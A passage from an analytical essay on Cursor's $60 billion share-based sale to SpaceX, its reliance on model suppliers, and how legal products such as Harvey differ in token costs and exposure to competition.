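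On the opposite reading, Cursor sold itself because it could no longer depend on suppliers that were also its competitors. The main objection is that Cursor had a choice, since before the deal with SpaceX it was in talks to raise more than $2 billion at a valuation of over $50 billion.

However, $2 billion would not have been much for training frontier models. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX's capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter alone. An independent Cursor would probably have had to keep buying its best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The second reading therefore explains the sale better, though rivalry explains much of the growth that made Cursor worth buying.

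The price of $60 billion was about 22 times Cursor's annualized revenue in the spring. Cursor's owners preferred SpaceX shares to staying independent, and SpaceX wanted Cursor enough to issue them. But the price isn't evidence that Cursor was profitable, or that it would have been worth as much to a buyer without a model to train.

Payment in shares makes the price harder to interpret. If SpaceX's average share price was $150, Cursor's owners received 400 million shares worth $60 billion, but those shares would be worth only $48 billion if the price later fell to $120. SpaceX's market value was uncertain. Its shares had already fallen back by early August, and one market strategist said in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) that the listing had been about "hopes and dreams."

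Results since the sale are inconclusive. Morgan Stanley estimated that Cursor could add $2.5 billion to SpaceX's revenue in 2026 and $13 billion in 2027. SpaceX reported AI revenue of $7.56 billion for the third quarter, but this includes revenue from renting computing to Anthropic and Google, and Gerut's report gives no separate figure for Cursor.

Cursor's success is also a poor guide to how coding start-ups did as a group. Many companies built similar tools on the same models, and very few model developers can pay $60 billion to catch up. Programmers benefited most clearly, since they had cheap access to the best models in 2025 and could choose among several strong tools when Cursor raised its prices. They could still lose out if SpaceX starts to favor Grok over rival models.

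### How a legal product differs

Harvey, the product for law firms, has the same three suppliers but fewer of Cursor's problems. Lawyers probably use far fewer tokens than programmers. At the earlier averages for Claude, a legal product that charged $500 a month and used $75 of tokens would spend 15% of its revenue on models, while a coding tool that charged $200 and used $270 of tokens would spend 135%. Harvey doesn't publish accounts, so its actual margin could be quite different from this example.

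Model developers also know coding better than they know law. Their engineers use Claude Code and Codex every day and can tell at once when something doesn't work. Coding is also well suited to reinforcement learning because software can run a program and check the result. Nobody can test a contract clause that way, and a mistake may go unnoticed until the parties are in court years later.

Anthropic's plugins for lawyers didn't replace a law firm's whole system, but OpenAI's price list now includes a legal model, so Harvey may have only a few years' head start. Some medical products are better protected, because a model developer would need regulatory approval to compete with them.
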